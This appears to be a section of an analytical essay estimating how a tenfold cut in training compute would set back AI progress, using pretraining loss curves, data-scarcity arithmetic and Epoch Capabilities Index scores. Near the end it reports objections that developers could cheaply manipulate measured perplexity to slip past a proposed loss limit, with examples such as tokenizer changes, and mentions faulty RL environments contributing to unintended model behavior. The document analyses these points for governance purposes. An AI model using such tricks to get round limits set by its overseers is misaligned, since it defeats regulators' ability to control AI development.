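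How much faster depends on the floor *E* for OpenAI's test code, which nobody has published. It must be well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for a different text, because OpenAI's losses are already far below that. If the floor is 0.5 and the exponent is 0.154, then starting from a loss of 0.88, a year at the old slope would correspond to about 1.5-fold growth in effective pretraining compute, and a year at the new slope to about 30-fold growth. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that loss can suddenly start falling faster over time without a bend in the curve of loss against compute.

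Even before 2026, the fall wasn't steady. Loss dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At the old slope, that would take 3.6 years, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, at most about a year after GPT-3.5. GPT-4o followed 14 months later and improved on GPT-4 by less than 0.01. GPT-4.5, in February 2025, brought a larger drop, but loss rose again in later models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. A clock based on loss would have run backwards in 2025, even though OpenAI's models became much more capable that year through RL and reasoning.

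### Faster progress or catching up?

The new slope could mean that pretraining research has sped up, perhaps with the help of AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and used the improvements it had saved up. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for one or more further scale-ups.

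gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. Several facts fit it. OpenAI did move away from large pretraining runs with GPT-5, and its base models barely improved in 2024 and 2025 while its total computing capacity multiplied. It therefore had plenty of unused room to scale up. Pachocki himself speaks of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as something that could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think the 2026 improvements amount to one.

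If the faster fall in loss comes from a company catching up, it should slow within a few new base models, because the company can use its backlog of ideas and chips only once. If AI systems are now finding better training methods, the steep slope could last or become steeper. The losses published so far end too soon after the break to show which explanation is right.

If OpenAI was catching up, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to the long run, because the slow one covers the years in which OpenAI neglected pretraining and the fast one covers the months in which it caught up. The average over the whole period would be a better guide. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year.

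### Can we trust the measurements?

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that its losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens, but each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of this size would have hidden a good deal of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would explain some of the apparent plateau. It wouldn't explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

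The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible. OpenAI admits its test set is small, and Ord also objects that it contains only code. Developers have put more code into their training data in recent years, so a newer model could predict code better without improving much at anything else.

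Researchers have long known about this kind of problem. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code because they didn't want to assume that results on one kind carry over to others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on text collections from different years and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. They argue that loss on a fixed text can't fairly compare models trained on different data, because a model trained on text that resembles the test has an advantage.

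Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides the best evidence on Ord's objection. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used a version of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer and tested each model on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, though losses on individual datasets within them sometimes correlated less strongly. A code-only test therefore probably ranks models in much the same order as a broader one. But none of these models was OpenAI's, and loss on code could still fall somewhat faster than loss on other text despite the strong correlation.

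Plotting loss by date leaves out training compute, the variable that matters most for judging the effect of a compute cut. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. It would show whether OpenAI's models lie on one smooth curve, with most of the 2026 improvement coming from larger runs, or whether the newer models sit below the old curve because of better methods. A compute cut could undo most of the improvement if it came from larger runs, but OpenAI would keep much of it if it came from better methods.

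### Anthropic's loss curve

In December 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model to Anthropic's latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve is an unreleased model that the company uses internally, so the curve is hard to read as a record of what the public could use at each date.

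Loss also stayed nearly flat across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses too. A company can release several models after a single round of pretraining and improve each through RL, but loss falls only when it pretrains a better base model. It is therefore normal for loss to fall somewhat unevenly over time, even at a company that has no trouble with pretraining.

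On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. According to Faisal, Kaplan and McCandlish think outsiders have long overestimated what the biggest models cost to train. As with GPT-5, some of the best models did not use the most training compute.

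### What a tenfold cut would mean in loss

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shows how much the choice of slope matters. Faisal gives losses of 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a difference of at most 0.028. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 nine months apart. The table shows how long the same difference would take at other rates, and how long OpenAI would need to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.68, the far end of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

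| Yearly fall in loss | Time for a fall of 0.028 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (until early 2026) | 15 months | 3.6 years |
| 0.06 (rough average, 2022 to 2026) | 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 0.156 (since early 2026) | 2 months | 6 months |

To find the setback from a tenfold cut, we can calculate how much it would raise the loss of the 0.76 model, then find when OpenAI's models last had that loss. This again requires the floor *E*, which must be below 0.68 if Pachocki is right that models can reach that loss. The next table uses three values of *E* and the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues. It counts back from September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

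| Assumed floor *E* | Loss after a tenfold cut | OpenAI models near that level | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.96 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | More than 3 years |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (2026) | 1.5 years, or less than 1 year |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | Models from mid-2026 | About 4 months |

The floor matters so much because it determines how much of the loss a cut can affect. If most of the remaining 0.76 is unpredictable detail in the code, even a much smaller model does almost as well. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing the training compute and losses of a few of its models, which would let others estimate the floor and the exponent.

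The middle row would be ambiguous even if we knew the floor. OpenAI reached a loss of about 0.87 with GPT-4.5, went back to weaker base models, and returned to that level about a year later. The same cut in compute could therefore correspond to two different setbacks, depending on which date we count from. Loss may well be a smooth function of compute, so that OpenAI could predict quite accurately how much a tenfold cut would raise it. But the number of months that increase corresponds to depends on when OpenAI chose to train large base models, which it has done at irregular intervals.

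Pachocki's own proposal for slowing AI doesn't require converting loss into months of progress. He wants companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to pass each limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. The length of the pause would depend on how long the safety work takes.

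## What changes when training data runs short?

The conversions so far have assumed that developers can increase both model size and training text as compute grows. But web text grows by only 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers run out of text first, extra compute improves their models less, and cutting compute also has a different effect.

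### How much text a training run needs

Balanced training, the best split of a compute budget *C* between parameters (*N*) and tokens (*D*), takes about 20 tokens per parameter according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put this ratio into the rule that *C* is about 6*ND* and solve for *D*:

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

The ideal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute. The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the ideal amount is about 41 trillion tokens. Cutting compute tenfold lowers this by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to 13 trillion.

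Many developers use more text than this, which researchers call overtraining. They may accept a slightly worse result for the same training compute because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the balanced number of tokens per parameter, and Patel and Han write that frontier models use up to a hundred times as many. The table applies the formula to different ratios.

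| Training tokens per parameter | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (balanced) | 41 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 200 (about Llama 3 70B) | 129 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 600 (DeepSeek V4) | 224 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 2,000 (a hundred times the balanced ratio) | 408 trillion | 129 trillion |

A tenfold cut reduces the need by the same factor in every row, as long as the ratio stays the same. The ratio might change if developers also lost inference chips, because they would have more reason to keep their models small, and small models need more text to reach the same performance.

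### How much text there is

In a study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, based on a count of about 10 trillion tokens. In an update, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate rose fivefold because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than collections of books and papers. It rose by another factor of two to five because of evidence that developers can use the same text several times.

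The new estimate starts from the part of the web that search engines cover, which holds about 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use after developers remove duplicates. They estimated that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then, a balanced run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens, but they calculated that this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubted that developers could use it lawfully.

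The newest revision, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), is slightly more pessimistic about text. It reports that the training datasets of frontier language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to stop training runs from growing before 2030, because developers can also use model-written text, images, video and audio, which might enlarge the stock tenfold or more.

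The date depends heavily on how developers train. A balanced run the size of the largest known one would need about a seventh of the 300 trillion tokens, but a run with 2,000 tokens per parameter would need more than the whole stock. Statements from the companies conflict. *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a 2026 lecture, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet. It also quotes Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini project, who saw "no walls in sight" eleven months later. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 supports Vinyals's view so far.

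### Using the same text again

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models that had made several passes through the same text. Each further pass added less than the one before, with diminishing returns after about four, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Under this law, repetition can at most match the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much fresh text.

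Kim and colleagues then asked how good a model could become with fixed text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and began with the usual approach of adding passes and parameters. Loss fell at first and then rose because the models overfit, learning the training text too closely to predict new text well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowered loss by less than 0.1. The 2023 law doesn't account for this rise, since it predicts that loss falls with every pass.

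Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay is a training setting that discourages overfitting by pulling parameters toward zero. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. With it, larger models always did better. The best runs made 16 passes over the data for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and 8 passes for the two larger sizes.

Kim and colleagues measured the gain by how much more text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss. They extrapolated to an infinitely large model and got a factor of 2.29. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised it to 5.17. Among the models they actually trained, the best single model gave 2.09 and averaging five models gave 3.75. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, but a balanced frontier run needs about 25,000 times as much.

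If the 5.17-fold gain held at the frontier, it would postpone a shortage by about two years, because when compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed for a balanced run grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. It would also take much more compute. A balanced single pass through 200 million tokens uses a 10-million-parameter model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times that size and made eight passes, so training it took about 1,100 times as much compute. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) found that repetition also took more compute in particle physics, where models that repeated their data needed about ten times as much to reach the same loss.

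Developers could also keep more of the text they now throw away. Mohri and colleagues randomly sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared training on all the text with training on five filtered versions. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text once they had trained long enough. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

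The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gave better results than text selected by a widely used filter rose quickly with the size of the sample. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to become better at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run, or 4.7 years of growth at fivefold a year. The amount of useful text therefore depends partly on compute. If compute were cut, developers would need less text, but they would also have reason to filter it more strictly.

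### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data that AI models generate. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered the evidence for it mixed. Models repeatedly trained on other models' output produced more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. Synthetic data worked better in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers.

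Developers now seem to use synthetic data heavily, particularly for RL. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written data with checkable answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during RL. Small-scale results in pretraining are also encouraging. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was better than the first, and about as good as their estimate for an infinitely large model trained without synthetic data. The French company Pleias trained a 321-million-parameter model on a synthetic collection based on Wikipedia. According to *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds*, a news digest, the model had the best results in its size class on major benchmarks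 after training on fewer than 200 billion tokens.

Synthetic data takes compute to produce, because developers have to run a model to write the text and often run other programs or models to check it. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. With a tenth of the inference compute, the same models would produce 3.6 trillion a year. A developer that relies on synthetic data to overcome a text shortage would therefore lose much of its new data if its compute were cut that much.

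### How much past progress came from better data

Better data may also explain much of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argued in 2025. Patel and Han tested the idea in September 2026 by combining old models with new data and new models with old data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a published model recipe (a network design and its training settings), with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the web and used a program trained to recognize text that improves models.

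The researchers trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and ran further tests with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and data, then compared the models' scores on the ten OLMES benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain over the 2019 data (1.51-fold a year), and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe (1.24-fold a year). The two improvements hardly depended on each other, since adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But changing both at once gave a gain of only about 15-fold in six years (1.57-fold a year), while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Improvements that add up in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply when researchers convert them into compute.

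Patel and Han give several reasons why the split could be different at the frontier, where the largest known run was 50 million times bigger than their largest:

- Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from careful selection of data. Large models can learn from poorer text, as Mohri and colleagues also found, and a heavily filtered collection would be so small that they would have to repeat it dozens of times.
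- Some changes to models pay off mainly in large runs or with long texts. Others kept large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They made more compute usable, which doesn't show up as a saving at a small scale.
- The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse on them than the older OpenWebText, though it might do better on other tests or in larger runs.

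They also had limited ability to tune the training settings, and they didn't test synthetic or expert-written data. The result is good evidence that data matters a lot in small runs, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably doesn't hold for frontier models.

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined. Most of the data collections are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. If a similar split applied elsewhere, a data shortage could greatly lengthen recovery from a compute cut. For example, if two thirds of a threefold yearly efficiency gain came from better data and that part stopped, the remaining gain would be about 1.44-fold a year, and recovery from a tenfold cut would take 6.3 years instead of 2.1. However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated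 researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different collections and comparing the results. Data progress might then speed up, if developers still had enough compute for the experiments.

### What a cut costs when text is scarce

The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how a data shortage changes the effect of a cut in compute. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of text and doesn't improve its methods. Let the reducible loss be 100 at the compute budget where a balanced run uses all of the text. The fitted exponents imply that about 55 of this comes from limited data and 45 from limited model size. With more compute, the developer can only make the model larger, which shrinks the 45 but leaves the 55 unchanged.

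| Training compute | Reducible loss with unlimited text | Reducible loss with fixed text | Rise after a tenfold cut, with fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 42% |
| 10 | 70.2 | 75.5 | 32% |
| 100 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 34.6 | 59.2 | 9% |

With unlimited text, the rise would be 42 percent in every row. A developer with a hundred times more compute than it needs for its text would see a rise of only 17 percent, because its last tenfold increase in compute had helped less. In a similar calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that the total gain from making models ever larger is at most about what a hundredfold increase in compute would give with enough text.

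But scarce text also slows progress, so the same difference in capability means a longer lag. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and one developer's reducible loss is 10 percent higher than another's. With unlimited text, the weaker developer is less than five months behind. If the amount of text is fixed and the stronger developer is at a compute of 100, the weaker one is about 11 months behind.

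If compute is the only source of progress, the two effects cancel out. A developer with 100 units of compute had 10 units about 1.4 years earlier, so a tenfold cut means a setback of 1.4 years whether or not text is scarce. But if developers also learned to get twice as much out of the same text each year, they would keep that knowledge after a cut from 100 to 10, and the setback would be only about 0.6 years. If the improvement continued during the cut, they would recover in 1.2 years. If it stopped when the cut began, the setback would still be 0.6 years, because the setback depends on past progress, but they wouldn't recover until they got more compute.

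A large enough cut in compute ends the text shortage. Starting from a compute of 10, a tenfold cut returns the developer to balanced training and raises reducible loss by 32 percent. A second tenfold cut raises it by a further 42 percent, the same increase as with unlimited text, for a total of 89 percent. A text shortage would therefore soften the effect of a 90 percent cut, the kind Buterin proposes, much more than that of a 99 percent cut.

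For now, developers can avoid much of the shortage by overtraining less, which means training a larger model on less text and accepting higher inference costs. The largest known run used about a hundredth of the compute at which balanced training would exhaust the text. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs will take nearly three years to reach that level. In the next year or two, a cut in training compute would therefore probably raise pretraining loss by nearly as much as it would with unlimited text.

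## Do benchmark scores follow compute and loss?

Pretraining loss describes a base model that only predicts text. Governments and customers care more about what the finished model can do. Developers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Among models that share the same training methods, benchmark scores rise fairly regularly with compute. Cutting compute tenfold sets scores back by about eight months at the average pace of progress since late 2024. In mid-2024, the same cut would have set them back by more than a year. Scores follow loss less closely than they follow compute, because RL has raised scores a great deal while leaving loss almost unchanged.

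### Why a single benchmark makes a poor clock

Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near zero while the questions are too hard, climb quickly for a while, and flatten again once the best models answer nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the curve with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

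*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50 percent. The slope *α* is larger when the tasks are more similar in difficulty.

At the flat ends of the curve, scores understate differences in capability between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a capability drop of 0.39, roughly the effect of a tenfold cut in training compute, would lower a score of 50 percent to 17 percent. The same drop would lower a score of 99 percent only to about 95 percent, and a score of 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

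Benchmarks also saturate, so a measure of progress that covers several years has to combine easy tests with hard ones. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grows by about 0.55 units a year, and at that rate the best score on this benchmark would rise from 5 to 95 percent in 2.7 years. In practice, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In its data, one version of GPT-5 mini solved 78 percent of the problems in a mock high-school mathematics competition but only 19 percent of those in FrontierMath, a much harder collection.

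### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of capability that Epoch AI builds with the method of Ho and colleagues. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared this way, provided that other models connect the tests they did take. The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to grow steadily with either.

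Reducing capability to one number leaves some of the variation in scores unexplained. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Some of the prediction errors were systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which suggests that Anthropic had trained them more heavily for programming.

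Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The two models are 0.84 apart in the original paper's units, so one of those units is about 24 points.

Before fitting the index, Epoch AI sets the score for random guessing to zero and adjusts for faulty questions, which made up 43 percent of the first three tiers in the original version of FrontierMath. It keeps each model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, including how long the model reasons. The index therefore describes models that have plenty of inference compute. If a developer lost most of its inference chips, it might have to give customers shorter reasoning and worse answers, but its models' index scores would stay the same. Ho and colleagues also point out that the scale leaves out speed and price.

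### What a tenfold cut does to the index

To connect capability with training compute *F*, Ho and colleagues used a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

The slope *k* is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods raise *b*, so a model reaches a higher capability with the same compute. Estimating *k* separately from *b* requires models that differ in compute but share their algorithms and data. Enough information was available for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the average slope was 0.168.

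A tenfold cut lowers ln(*F*) by 2.30, which lowers capability by 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units, or about nine ECI points. Dividing by the yearly gain of the frontier gives the setback:

0.39 / 0.55 ≈ 0.70 years

This is the setback formula from the first section in different units. A gain of 0.55 a year with a slope of 0.168 means effective compute grows 26-fold a year, faster than the 15-fold growth in several of the earlier examples. The 95 percent interval for the frontier gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives setbacks of 0.58 to 0.86 years.

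Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone, with training compute held fixed, would raise capability by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about sixfold a year, and better methods would take 1.3 years to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Both figures depend on the slope of capability against compute, which adds a good deal of uncertainty, as the results for the three families show.

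| Model family | Slope *k* | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Setback from a tenfold cut (years) | Recovery time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 0.7 | 1.3 |

With the statistical uncertainty within each family included, the efficiency gain could be anywhere from onefold (no gain) to 50-fold a year. A low slope makes compute look less useful and better methods look responsible for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues are therefore suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to drop it.

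More recent scores don't settle whether the gains from compute shrink as models grow. In a table from Epoch AI that runs to summer 2026, the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters scores 15 points above the one with 7 billion. Both were trained on the same data, so the larger model used about ten times the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters added 14 points, or about 8 for each tenfold increase in compute. Most of that gain came between 8 billion and 70 billion. However, the smaller models' scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so the apparent flattening may not be real.

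The weakest step is applying any of these slopes to today's frontier models. The LLaMA models score between 96 and 129, and Meta released them before large-scale RL became common. A cut in compute could lower a reasoning model's score by more than nine points if RL works better on larger base models, but would lower it by less if the slope flattens.

### How the pace of the index changed

Epoch AI calculates that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a cut in compute lowers a model's score by nine points, the loss takes a year and a half to make up at the slower rate but only eight months at the faster one, even though the effect on the model is the same.

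Estimates of the change differ somewhat in size and date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward, and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterward. That was weak evidence by itself, because their method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's later study of four capability measures, covered in the first section, tested how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, using separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models was among the best options. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier trend.

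We can look up in past scores when the frontier was nine points lower, rather than estimate it from a trend line. The table shows the results for four dates. All the scores except the last come from Epoch AI.

| Best model at the time | Score | Score after a tenfold cut | When the frontier was at that level | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 129 | 120 | Before GPT-4 (March 2023) | More than 14 months |
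| o3 (April 2025) | 147 | 138 | Between September and December 2024 | 4 to 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162 | 153 | November or December 2025 | 6 to 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | 165 | After early August 2026 | About 3 months at most |

The score of 174 comes from the website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's index. The bottom row is less reliable than the others because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. GPT-4 has 126 points in the summer table but 122 on Globaia's chart. At 14 points a year, a four-point shift near the top of the scale would change the setback by about three months.

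Even so, 174 is about six points more than the 14-point trend would have predicted from the June score. The extra gain could be a one-time jump or the start of a steeper climb. In either case, the setback from a cut in compute would be unusually short at first. It would stay short if the climb remained steeper, but would return to normal after a few months if the gain was a one-time jump.

The cause of the earlier acceleration matters for that question. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread of short posts on LessWrong, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI. The company's progress roughly doubled in speed and it took the lead, so for a while the frontier trend was OpenAI's own trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and because Anthropic had been improving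 a little faster than OpenAI before either change, it then caught up and took the lead.

Epoch AI's scores fit this account of Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

nostalgebraist doubts the common view that the 2025 change came from AI systems helping to write the code for new models, because each company sped up only once and by about the same factor. nostalgebraist suspects instead that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later. If so, the rate is high because two companies adopted the same method at different times, and it needn't rise further when the next company adopts it.

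A METR chart based on Anthropic's in-house version of the index has also contributed to this debate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it in several ways, for example with only public models or only one size of model. METR's line rises by 29 points a year in the recent period. At that rate, losing nine points would be a setback of less than four months. dprkay thinks the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. There are so few models that quite different lines fit the data.

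The acceleration was also uneven across skills. Epoch AI found it in three measures that consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can easily apply RL. It found none in WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. But if progress in some skills has kept its old pace, a cut that set models back eight months in mathematics could set them back considerably more in those skills.

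### Similar loss, different scores

Kaplan's December 2026 article on Anthropic's loss curve contains the clearest evidence that loss and benchmark scores can diverge. He compared models' losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the index. The table combines the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
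|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 | 142 |

The two versions of the index agree to within about two points, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. On the ECI, o3 scores 18 points above GPT-4o, although OpenAI released it only 11 months later and its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. At the average LLaMA slope, an 18-point gain would require about a hundred times as much effective compute. As Lorica observes, much of the improvement came from RL.

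For GPT-4.5, by contrast, OpenAI focused on pretraining. Its loss was nearly 0.03 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was nine points higher, which is about what the LLaMA slope predicts for a tenfold increase in effective compute. Better pretraining clearly raised scores, but RL raised them more over the same period. Dating models by loss would therefore place GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, while dating them by benchmark scores would place it well behind.

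This is the first of Kaplan's three objections to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, explains that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training, at almost no cost, to raise the measured loss without making the model worse. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward RL, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

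Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a company could manipulate perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick but might struggle to judge a company that switched to a new tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL and other later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favor the proposal, because even an incomplete limit would slow development and companies could add other limits later.

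A compute cut is harder to get around in these ways, because RL also needs chips, both to generate a model's attempts at tasks and to update the model. A company can't escape the cut by moving its effort from pretraining to RL, but it can spend its remaining compute on whichever stage gives the larger gain. If RL gives more, the rise in loss after a cut will overstate how much capability the finished model loses.

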